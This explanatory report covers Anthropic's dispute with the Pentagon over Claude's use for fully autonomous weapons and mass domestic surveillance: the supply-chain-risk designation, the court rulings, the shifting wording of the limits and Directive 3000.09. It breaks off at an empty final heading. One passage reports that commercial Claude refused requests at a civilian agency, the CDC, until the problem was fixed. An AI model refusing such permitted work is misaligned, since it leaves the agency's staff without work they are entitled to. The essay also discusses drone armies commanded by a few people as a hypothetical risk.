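# Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in its dispute with the Pentagon

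## What is the dispute and how did it reach the courts?

Anthropic, an American AI company, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) have been in dispute since late 2025 over how the military may use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic refuses to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wants the right to "all lawful uses", a contract term that would leave the law as the only limit. When Anthropic would not give up its two limits, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security. Anthropic challenged the finding in two federal courts. A district judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon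 in September. In late November, Anthropic was still waiting to learn whether the full appeals court would rehear the case.

### The parties

Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that aim to serve a public purpose as well as earn a profit. Its stated purpose is the safe development of AI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive and a co-founder, handled much of the dispute himself, in emails, at a meeting with Hegseth and in public statements.

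Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of data and writes replies to users' requests. If a customer connects it to other software, it can also act for the user, for example by looking up information or working through a long task with little supervision. Like other language models, it can produce wrong or unexpected results, and the risk rises when no one is watching each step.

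The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, and the court papers use that name. Hegseth heads the department, and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, was its chief negotiator with Anthropic. Michael later gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum.

### Claude on military networks before 2026

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They got access to it largely through other companies. By November 2024 Anthropic had partnered with Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, and with Palantir, whose data-analysis software the armed forces already used widely. Much of Claude's spread through the military came through Palantir.

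From March 2025 the Pentagon used these partners' platforms to run Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, which the commercial Claude may refuse to work with. Government customers might also want a separate version because the commercial model can refuse other requests, as it did in 2025 at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix that problem.

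In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable models) to put its models on the government's classified networks. The tasks he listed included intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation.

Anthropic gained several government approvals and agreements over the same period. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, authorized Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth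 up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

All of this took place under a usage policy, the rules a customer accepts for using Claude. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company has never offered a model to any customer without one. Anthropic can relax the rules for particular customers, and by January 2026 the Pentagon's version permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. That version had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, including when the Pentagon granted the security clearance. The policy is only a term in a contract, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot technically enforce it on the Pentagon's systems.

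### What a supply chain risk designation does

Governments worry that an enemy could reach their computer systems through their suppliers. A supplier might hide a flaw in its software, or a foreign intelligence service might force it to. Two American laws let the secretary of defense shut out such a supplier, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic.

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which dates back to 2010, defines supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system to spy on it or disrupt it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, military command, or weapons. The secretary may exclude a risky source from supplying these systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the section does not let him exclude a company from other agencies' business or forbid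 defense contractors to deal with it on unrelated work.

Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed the act with recent cases in mind involving Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. The section's definition of risk is similar but adds data theft, and its scope is wider because it covers software and information technology services generally. It permits four kinds of exclusion from prime contracts and subcontracts, and Hegseth ordered all four for all of Anthropic's covered products. According to the Pentagon, this means that Anthropic may not supply the department and that contractors may not use Claude while working on Pentagon contracts. A designation can also start an interagency process that ends in a ban across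 the federal government. Anthropic told the appeals court that it knew of no earlier designation under section 4713.

Both laws require the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also normally gives the company notice and 30 days to respond before the decision, but Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent national security interests and acted without waiting.

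Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the two laws send challenges to different courts. Under the 2018 act, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026), an excluded company may petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice. No trial court hears the case first. That procedure does not cover section 3252, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that section in a federal trial court in Northern California. There it could also challenge the public orders that President Donald Trump and Hegseth had issued on social media. A victory in one court leaves the other designation in place, so Anthropic could win in California and still be shut out of Pentagon contracts.

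Anthropic stood to lose more than the $200 million agreement. Over a hundred corporate customers contacted the company about the government's measures, many of them unsure whether they could keep using Claude. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Chronology

- January 9, 2026: Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He did so in the middle of negotiations with Anthropic. The Pentagon had demanded similar wording in the fall of 2025, when the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform.

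- February 24: Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law under which the government can compel companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

- February 26: Amodei refused in a public statement. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand, and he acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

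- February 27: At 3:47 p.m. Trump ordered every federal agency, in a post on Truth Social, to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for the Pentagon and other agencies to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic at all. Some agencies began cutting off access to Claude that same day.

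- March 3: Hegseth signed the formal determinations under sections 3252 and 4713, relying on Michael's memorandum and on recommendations from the department's acquisition and information chiefs.

- March 4: Anthropic received written notice of both designations, in letters carrying the previous day's date.

- March 5: Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, announced that the company would go to court. He told customers that the designation applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the same day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

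- March 9: Anthropic filed both lawsuits. Beck (2026), in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, described the California complaint, which had five counts. They included claims that the government had punished the company for its speech and had denied it a fair procedure. The petition in Washington made the same constitutional objections to the section 4713 designation.

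- March 26: Judge Rita Lin, who had the California case, issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a court decides the case. It blocked Trump's and Hegseth's February orders and the section 3252 designation. It did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to another supplier. The government appealed in April, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

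- April 8: Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. They did agree to hear the case quickly. In their view Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

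- May 19: The same three judges heard oral argument.

- June 3: The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it. Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its right to challenge the new decision, according to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The D.C. Circuit joined the two petitions on June 24.

- August 27: Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on facts that neither side disputes, on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She ruled for the government on the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and in favor of some of the agencies that Anthropic had sued.

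- September 25: The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Henderson dissented, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

- October 13: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, assessed the company's chances.

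## What do the two limits forbid, and what do they allow?

Anthropic accepts every lawful national security use of Claude except fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Borderline cases are harder to judge because Anthropic has worded the limits in several ways and the public has seen only part of the contracts that bound the Pentagon.

### How the wording shifts

Amodei's statement of February 26 gives the fullest wording of the limits. It describes fully autonomous weapons as systems that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. It gives an example of mass domestic surveillance but does not define it. Government agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive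 scale". An Anthropic spokesperson had already used both labels, mentioning "our hard limits around fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon may sever Anthropic relationship over AI safeguards*.

On February 27, after Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic added "of Americans" to the surveillance limit in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, which refers to "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans". Amodei dropped those two words on March 5. Four days later, the company's lawyers used other terms in Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the public rules for ordinary customers, uses none of these phrases in its clauses on weapons and surveillance, and it bans much more than the two limits do.

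| Text | Limit on weapons | Limit on surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 26 | "Fully autonomous weapons", with a definition | "Mass domestic surveillance", with an example |
| Anthropic, February 27 | "Fully autonomous weapons" | "The mass domestic surveillance of Americans" |
| Amodei, March 5 | "Fully autonomous weapons" | "Mass domestic surveillance" |
| Anthropic, March 9 | "Lethal autonomous warfare", in places "without human oversight" | "Surveillance of Americans en masse", also "mass surveillance of Americans" |
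| Anthropic, current public usage policy | Ban on developing weapons or operating software for them | Ban on tracking people without their consent |

Anthropic seems to treat the February and March phrases as equivalent. The complaint switches between two versions of the surveillance limit without comment. Judge Lin also mixed the two wordings, referring to "fully autonomous lethal weapons" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). But the differences could matter if these phrases went into a contract.

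One difference is that only the lawyers' wording includes the word "lethal". A system that picks out incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself fits Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, but is hard to call lethal if it destroys only missiles. Anthropic may well want to allow such systems. The complaint cites a February 25 NBC News article whose headline reports that Anthropic would let the military use its AI for missile defense. If that includes interceptors that fire without a human order, the lawyers' wording matches the company's position better than Amodei's does.

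The word "warfare" makes the limit broader than a limit on weapons alone. Command software that assigns targets to ordinary missiles is not a weapon, but a military that let it run on its own would be waging autonomous warfare. In the complaint, Anthropic also doubted that Claude would work safely if the Pentagon used it to "support" such warfare, which could include many activities far from the weapon.

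The surveillance phrases differ in whom they protect and where. A ban on domestic surveillance protects a French student living in Texas, while a ban on surveillance of Americans protects an American living in Paris. The February 27 wording covers only surveillance that is both domestic and of Americans, so it protects neither person. Elsewhere in the complaint, Anthropic refers to "U.S. persons", a term from intelligence law that covers permanent residents as well as citizens. Nothing suggests that the company meant to change the limit each time.

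### What Anthropic accepts

In his February statement, Amodei endorsed a wide range of military work. He listed analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the existing uses of Claude, and he repeated the list on March 5. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies). He also called partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defense of democracy. On February 27, Anthropic said it supports all lawful uses of AI for national security apart from the two exceptions.

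Anthropic does not object to autonomy by itself. According to the complaint, one suitable defense use of Claude is autonomously completing complex software projects for offensive and defensive cyber operations. A cyberattack on a hospital's power supply can kill people, and an AI could choose the target and carry out the attack alone. None of the texts settles whether the code used in such an attack would count as a weapon under the weapons limit.

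The limit on weapons is also provisional. Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he refused them because today's models are not reliable enough. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, so the limit does not cover all research on such weapons. He attached no similar condition to the surveillance limit. Anthropic objects mainly to the surveillance itself, which it called a violation of fundamental rights, although it also says in its complaint that AI surveillance is prone to error.

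Anthropic argued that the limits had little practical effect on the military. On February 27, it wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, they had not affected a single government mission. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. But according to the complaint, the Pentagon had raised no problem with the usage terms before the talks began.

### Looser rules for national security customers

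The military could do very little with Claude under the public usage policy. The current version forbids customers to develop or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to put weapons on drones. It makes no exception for weapons under human control. It also forbids them to track a person's location, communications or associations without consent, even "through analysis of previously collected data". It lists battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. This ban applies whether they track one person or millions.

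The policy lets Anthropic sign contracts that adapt its rules to a government agency's mission and legal powers, provided that Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

Anthropic first used this flexibility cautiously. *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published when Claude 3 was the current model family, announced exceptions that let a few agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, expose covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or give early warning of military activity. All the other rules stayed in place, including those on malicious cyber operations and on "the design or use of weapons". The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 on the company's own risk scale, not those in higher risk categories.

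Anthropic's government terms also still excluded domestic surveillance, and at that stage the ban was not limited to mass surveillance. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* lists "domestic surveillance" without qualification among the excluded uses. When deciding how far to adapt its rules for an agency, Anthropic considered, among other things, whether the agency was willing to keep discussing them with the company. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* also describes a general restriction on domestic surveillance and contrasts it with OpenAI's policy, which restricted only "unauthorized monitoring" and so might permit monitoring that the law authorizes.

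Anthropic then loosened its restrictions in stages. The district court found that by January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In talks that began in the fall of 2025, the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The two limits that remained are much narrower than the rules they came from. The first exceptions barred government agencies from using Claude in any weapon, but by February 2026 Anthropic's position allowed this as long as a human stayed involved. The ban on all domestic surveillance had also been narrowed to a ban on mass surveillance.

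The wording on weapons became stricter for ordinary customers. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, preserves an older clause on its page *Anthropic Usage Policy*. The clause bans customers from producing, modifying or designing weapons and from developing "weaponization and delivery processes", but it does not mention operating a weapon. The references to targeting and engagement were added later, probably in the latest change recorded on its page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas detected in October 2026, well after the lawsuits began.

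Anthropic's complaint says that the policy had "by its terms" always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. The older clause weakens that claim, because a reader would have had to infer the prohibition from a ban on building weapons. However, Anthropic described the policy as covering the "use" of weapons when it announced the first government exceptions, so this reading predates the lawsuit.

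### Were the limits in the Pentagon's contracts?

Amodei wrote on February 26 that the two uses "have never been included in our contracts with the Department of War". Anthropic's complaint asserted that the Pentagon "had previously agreed to those same conditions". These statements are compatible if Amodei meant that no contract had ever permitted the uses. They can look contradictory because his statement could also mean that the contracts never addressed the subject. The complaint's claim is stronger, because a contract can fail to permit something without forbidding it.

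In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon's version of the usage policy had always prohibited both uses. But the March order quotes an Anthropic declaration that is worded more cautiously. It states that since March 2025 the policy had "imposed broad restrictions that would have prohibited" them. That sounds like general rules on weapons and surveillance that covered both uses without naming them. If so, the two limits may have become separate, named exceptions only during the negotiations.

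According to the August order, the companies through which the department ran Claude accepted the usage policy. The Pentagon itself may therefore have agreed only in the sense that it used a supplier's software on the supplier's terms. There is no sign that it negotiated over these two restrictions before the fall of 2025.

The July 2025 agreement was different because Anthropic signed it directly with the Pentagon. Anthropic announced it as a "prototype other transaction agreement", a flexible type of contract outside the ordinary procurement rules. According to the complaint, the company was to help identify possible uses of Claude and eventually design a prototype service.

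Parts of that agreement are now public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover the July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Intended uses ranged from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence. Under all four agreements, the company and the department would also exchange information.

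Such a broad purpose would not by itself exclude an autonomous weapon or a surveillance program. Any ban had to come from the usage terms, and little about those terms is public. The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the pages. As of September 2026 it had released a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks but not the equivalent papers for Anthropic, whose model had been on those networks longest. During the dispute, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that outsiders knew few details of either the contract signed in 2025 or the one under negotiation.

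The evidence supports a modest reading of Amodei's statement, since no known contract allowed either use. It also supports the claim that the Pentagon worked for about a year under terms that ruled both out. But no public document shows that the department accepted the two limits in the form Anthropic later defended.

### Six uses sorted

In late February 2026, Anthropic's position was that the Pentagon could use Claude for any lawful national security purpose outside the two limits. Under that position, three of the six example uses below are allowed, two are barred and one is unclear.

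The two limits allow Claude to summarize foreign intercepts. Amodei supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". The complaint confirms that the government's terms already let agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence they had lawfully collected. Civilian customers may not do this.

The limits also allow a system that proposes targets to a commander. The commander still decides, so the system does not take humans "out of the loop entirely", and Amodei listed operational planning among the accepted uses. Anthropic's public usage policy bans targeting, so it would forbid a private company from using the same software.

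The limits also allow a drone that finds a target and waits for a human to approve the strike. It automates the selection of the target but not the decision to attack, and Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon requires both. The drone is partially autonomous, like the weapons he praised. The government terms that Anthropic first announced would have forbidden it, because they kept the ban on using Claude in weapons.

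Every version of the limit bars a drone swarm that picks and strikes human targets on its own. It is the plainest case of a weapon that automates "selecting and engaging targets", and in the complaint Anthropic refused to let Claude help field weapons that "may kill without human oversight". The Pentagon would be freer to build such a swarm under an "all lawful uses" contract. According to *All Lawful Use*, the only known rule specific to autonomous weapons is the department's own policy, which the department can change.

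The surveillance limit bars agencies from profiling Americans in bulk from purchased location data. This closely matches the example in Amodei's February 26 statement of buying records of Americans' movements and assembling them into a "comprehensive picture". He conceded that the purchase is currently legal, so here too the limit forbids something that an "all lawful uses" contract would permit.

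It is unclear whether the Pentagon could use Claude to investigate one named suspect in the United States. Surveillance of a single person is not "mass" surveillance or surveillance "en masse", so the limit does not forbid it. If the suspect is a possible foreign spy, the investigation is counterintelligence, which Amodei expressly supported. An ordinary criminal case, such as a burglary, is less clear because it is unrelated to national security, and Anthropic opened Claude to other lawful uses "for national security". Anthropic's public policy forbids customers to use Claude for decisions on whom to investigate or for monitoring in law enforcement investigations. Whether the Pentagon's terms waived those rules depends on clauses that are not public.

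### Terms left undefined

"Fully" is the most important undefined word in the weapons limit. Requiring a human to approve each strike clearly satisfies Anthropic. Both wordings also seem to allow a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself while a human watches and steps in only to stop it, because that human is not "out of the loop entirely" and does provide "human oversight". It is less clear whether they allow an officer to launch a weapon that selects its own targets within an area and cannot be called back. Neither wording sets a minimum standard for the review, so an officer who approves a hundred proposals an hour counts as in the loop, though he may be checking almost nothing.

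Anthropic has written more exact rules for civilian uses. Under its current usage policy, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" high-risk advice, such as a medical diagnosis, and have the authority to change it. Where Claude controls dangerous equipment, someone must be able to monitor the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Similar rules for weapons would prohibit officers from approving everything unread, and would prohibit weapons that no one can recall. They would also be awkward in war, where an enemy may jam the radio link. Anthropic has not referred to these rules in its public statements on the Pentagon.

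The weapons limit also doesn't specify how directly Claude must be involved with a weapon for the limit to apply. Amodei wrote of AI systems that "power" fully autonomous weapons, and the company's statement a day later referred to models "used in" them. Both phrases fit a model that directs a drone in flight better than one that only writes the targeting software in advance and plays no part in the flight.

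"Mass" has no number attached to it, and it could mean either that an agency watches a great many people or that it watches people it does not suspect of anything. An agency that checks the phone locations of 200 people who attended a protest is watching few people but has no particular suspect. Amodei's example involves both a huge scale and the absence of suspicion, so it does not show whether either alone would make surveillance "mass."

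Amodei supported lawful counterintelligence but opposed the mass analysis of Americans' movements, and a single search can involve both. For example, an agency could buy the location records of everyone who passed a foreign embassy in Washington during a year and ask Claude to find the person who is meeting a spy.

"Surveillance" is somewhat clearer. Amodei's example is buying and combining data that others collected, which goes beyond the cameras and wiretaps the word suggests in everyday speech. Under that meaning, an agency that analyzes records it has bought is conducting surveillance, though it might argue otherwise. The public usage policy also counts the use of data collected earlier as surveillance. But an example in a press statement does not bind the Pentagon, so the definition would have to be in the contract.

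## Why does Anthropic refuse fully autonomous weapons?

Anthropic's main reason is that current AI models make too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei has also argued that a machine may lack the judgment of a soldier, who can refuse an unlawful order, and that a fleet of such machines would let very few people command a large force. Better models would remove the main reason but only part of the worry about judgment, and they would make the concentration of power more dangerous.

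### Reliability

In his February statement, Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that Anthropic would not knowingly sell a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. In an interview a day later, published as CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said such a weapon might shoot a civilian or fire on its own side. He blamed a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that their developers have not solved.

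Anthropic said in its complaint that language models are unpredictable because they sample their replies from a probability distribution instead of following predefined rules. A model may therefore give two different answers to the same question, and either may be false. A chat user can check an answer before acting on it, but once a weapon has fired, it is too late to check the decision.

Engineers can remove most of the variation that comes from sampling by setting a model to always give its most probable answer. But if that answer is that a school bus is a troop carrier, the model will make the same mistake every time. Soldiers make different mistakes in different places, but copies of one model share its weaknesses, so ten thousand drones running it could all misread the same kind of vehicle on the same morning.

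The complaint is more cautious than Amodei's statement. In it, Anthropic said that it had never trained or tested Claude, including the Claude Gov models, for lethal autonomous warfare, and that "at least at present" Claude could not do such work responsibly without human oversight. Without such tests, Anthropic doesn't know how often Claude would strike the wrong target, and Amodei's statement cites no error rate. The rate might be low, but anyone who wants to use a weapon among civilians should first have evidence that it works.

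A model's error rate would also have to be compared with that of soldiers, who misidentify targets too. Automation has sometimes made weapons safer. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a conversation with the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, the speakers credited existing precision weapons with greater accuracy and fewer civilian casualties than older bombing. Those weapons mostly run narrow software that does a single job, such as homing in on a target someone has already chosen, so their record is weak evidence about a general-purpose language model that chooses the target itself. Still, it shows that for errors to justify Anthropic's refusal, the model would have to make more of them than the people it replaces, or worse ones.

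Anthropic's reliability objection is limited to current models. Amodei told CBS News that the company was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons". When Anthropic sued, its newest models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later models may be reliable enough even if those are not.

Amodei offered to do joint research with the Pentagon, but wrote that it had not accepted. In the interview, he described building prototypes in a "sandbox", an isolated test environment. He said the Pentagon was not interested unless it could "do whatever they want right from the beginning". This is one side's account of private talks. The offer supports Anthropic's claim that it objects to the current state of the technology, since a company with a permanent moral objection would be unlikely to offer to help build the weapons. But Amodei did not name a test that a model would have to pass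 or an error rate at which Anthropic would drop the limit, so the company alone decides when the technology is ready.

### Judgment and the power to refuse

Amodei also argues in his statement that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. Judgment can mean two things here.

One is the ability to read a situation. A soldier may notice that an enemy fighter is trying to surrender, or that the figure on the roof is a child with a toy gun. A better model might detect these things at least as well as a person, so in this sense the judgment argument is the same as the reliability argument.

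The other is a soldier's ability to refuse an order, such as one to fire on a peaceful crowd. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reported that Amodei warned in March that AI-controlled weapons could remove this human check from the battlefield. He had already applied the idea to dictatorships in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be".

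A more reliable model would not restore that check. A military buyer calls a weapon reliable when it does what its commander intends, and such a weapon would carry out an unlawful order as accurately as a lawful one. A developer could instead train the model to refuse unlawful orders, much as Claude already refuses some requests. But generals are unlikely to want a weapon that cancels an attack based on its own reading of the law of war, and an enemy could try to trick it into refusing. Anthropic itself made Claude Gov less likely to refuse than the commercial version. So the argument from refusal would probably still apply to better models, unless armed forces come to accept weapons that disobey orders.

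Human refusal is an unreliable check, since soldiers have carried out massacres under orders. But Amodei's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a commander who relies on thousands of people risks some of them refusing, which seems correct.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons go further and hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a growing number of states and nongovernmental organizations want to regulate or ban these weapons because of ethical concerns. Amodei came close to the view that machines should never make such decisions when he told CBS News that officers have a right to make decisions about war and "not turn it over completely to a machine". But he also thinks democracies may one day need these weapons, so he can't hold that view without exceptions.

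### Too few people in command

The argument about concentration of power appears mainly in Amodei's essay and interviews. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by AI and all coordinated by a stronger AI. Such a force might defeat any army in the world and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around. His main fear was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", because one person or a handful of people could run a drone army "without needing any other humans to cooperate".

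He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few people to run them that a government might get around these safeguards.

In the CBS News interview, Amodei described ten million drones controlled by one person or a small group. DroneXL (2026) reported that the Chinese military had shown one operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones in January. At that ratio, ten million drones would still need 50,000 operators, any of whom might refuse an order to attack their own city. Amodei wanted to know "who is holding the button and who can say no".

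The risk that someone could use a drone army to seize power grows as the drones become more reliable, because an army that often shot the wrong people would be a poor tool for doing so. Of Amodei's reasons, this one gains the most force as models improve.

But this argument rests on a hypothetical scenario, since nobody commands ten million autonomous drones. It also gives weak support to the weapons limit, because the limit keeps many people involved only if each attack takes some human time and attention. If one officer may approve a thousand strikes with a single click, a small group could command a huge force and still keep a human in the loop. Amodei fears that too few people would be able to say no. His essay addresses that fear more closely by proposing direct oversight of such weapons, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, rather than a ban. He called domestic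 mass surveillance a "bright red line", but he found the line on autonomous weapons harder to draw because they have legitimate uses in defending democracies.

The February statement only hints at this argument, in a sentence about "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". The paragraph of the complaint that explains the weapons limit cites Claude's lack of training, testing and present ability. Anthropic's formal documents therefore rely on the reason most likely to become outdated, and the company left its most lasting reason to an essay and a television interview. This may have been a good legal strategy, since a court will more readily accept a company's view of its own product than its fears about a future government. But it also made the limit look more temporary than Amodei's full view suggests.

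American forces are moving towards large numbers of unmanned weapons. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to combine the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memorandum that set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Unmanned weapons need not be fully autonomous, and every American force has a commander, so the plan is not evidence of the army Amodei described. The memorandum does bear on his wish for oversight from outside the executive, because under it the secretary of defense "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

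### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's policy on fully autonomous weapons in 2012. The version in force when Anthropic refused was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It sets design and testing standards and requires senior officials to approve certain weapons twice, but it does not ban fully autonomous weapons.

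Its definition is broader than Amodei's. A weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator supervises and can stop also fall under this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has chosen, though it may find, track and rank potential targets and decide when to fire. The operator may choose a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of one model.

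Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, in the sense of someone who approves every attack, though people often read it that way. The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, and its review guidelines refer to human judgment in "planning and employment processes". A commander who studies an area, sets a time limit and releases a weapon that then picks its own targets there may have exercised enough judgment.

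The review works in steps:

1. Officials decide whether the weapon needs senior review at all. Semi-autonomous weapons do not. Nor do certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, or weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

2. Before formal development, three officials must approve any other autonomous weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area or else stop or ask its operator, and that the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.

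3. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the one for research. By then, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures. The developers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

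4. If the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings later change so much that the weapon falls outside its approval, the review starts again.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the approvals, but the general requirement of human judgment remains. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a law passed by Congress, requires the secretary of defense to give notice of such waivers.

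One of the officials who must approve development, the under secretary for research and engineering, is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator with Anthropic.

The directive and Anthropic's limit sort weapons differently:

| System | Senior review under the 2023 directive? | Anthropic's weapons limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds a target and waits for approval | No, semi-autonomous | Allows it |
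| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No, exempt | Seems to allow it |
| Supervised swarm that selects and attacks people | Yes | Seems to allow it |
| Swarm that selects and attacks people with nobody supervising | Yes | Forbids it |
| AI that chooses and attacks computer networks | No, the directive excludes cyber capabilities | Unclear |

The Pentagon's policy on supervised weapons aimed at people is in one way stricter than Anthropic's. It requires two rounds of high-level approval, while Anthropic seems to require only that a human is watching.

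### Does the directive already cover the risk?

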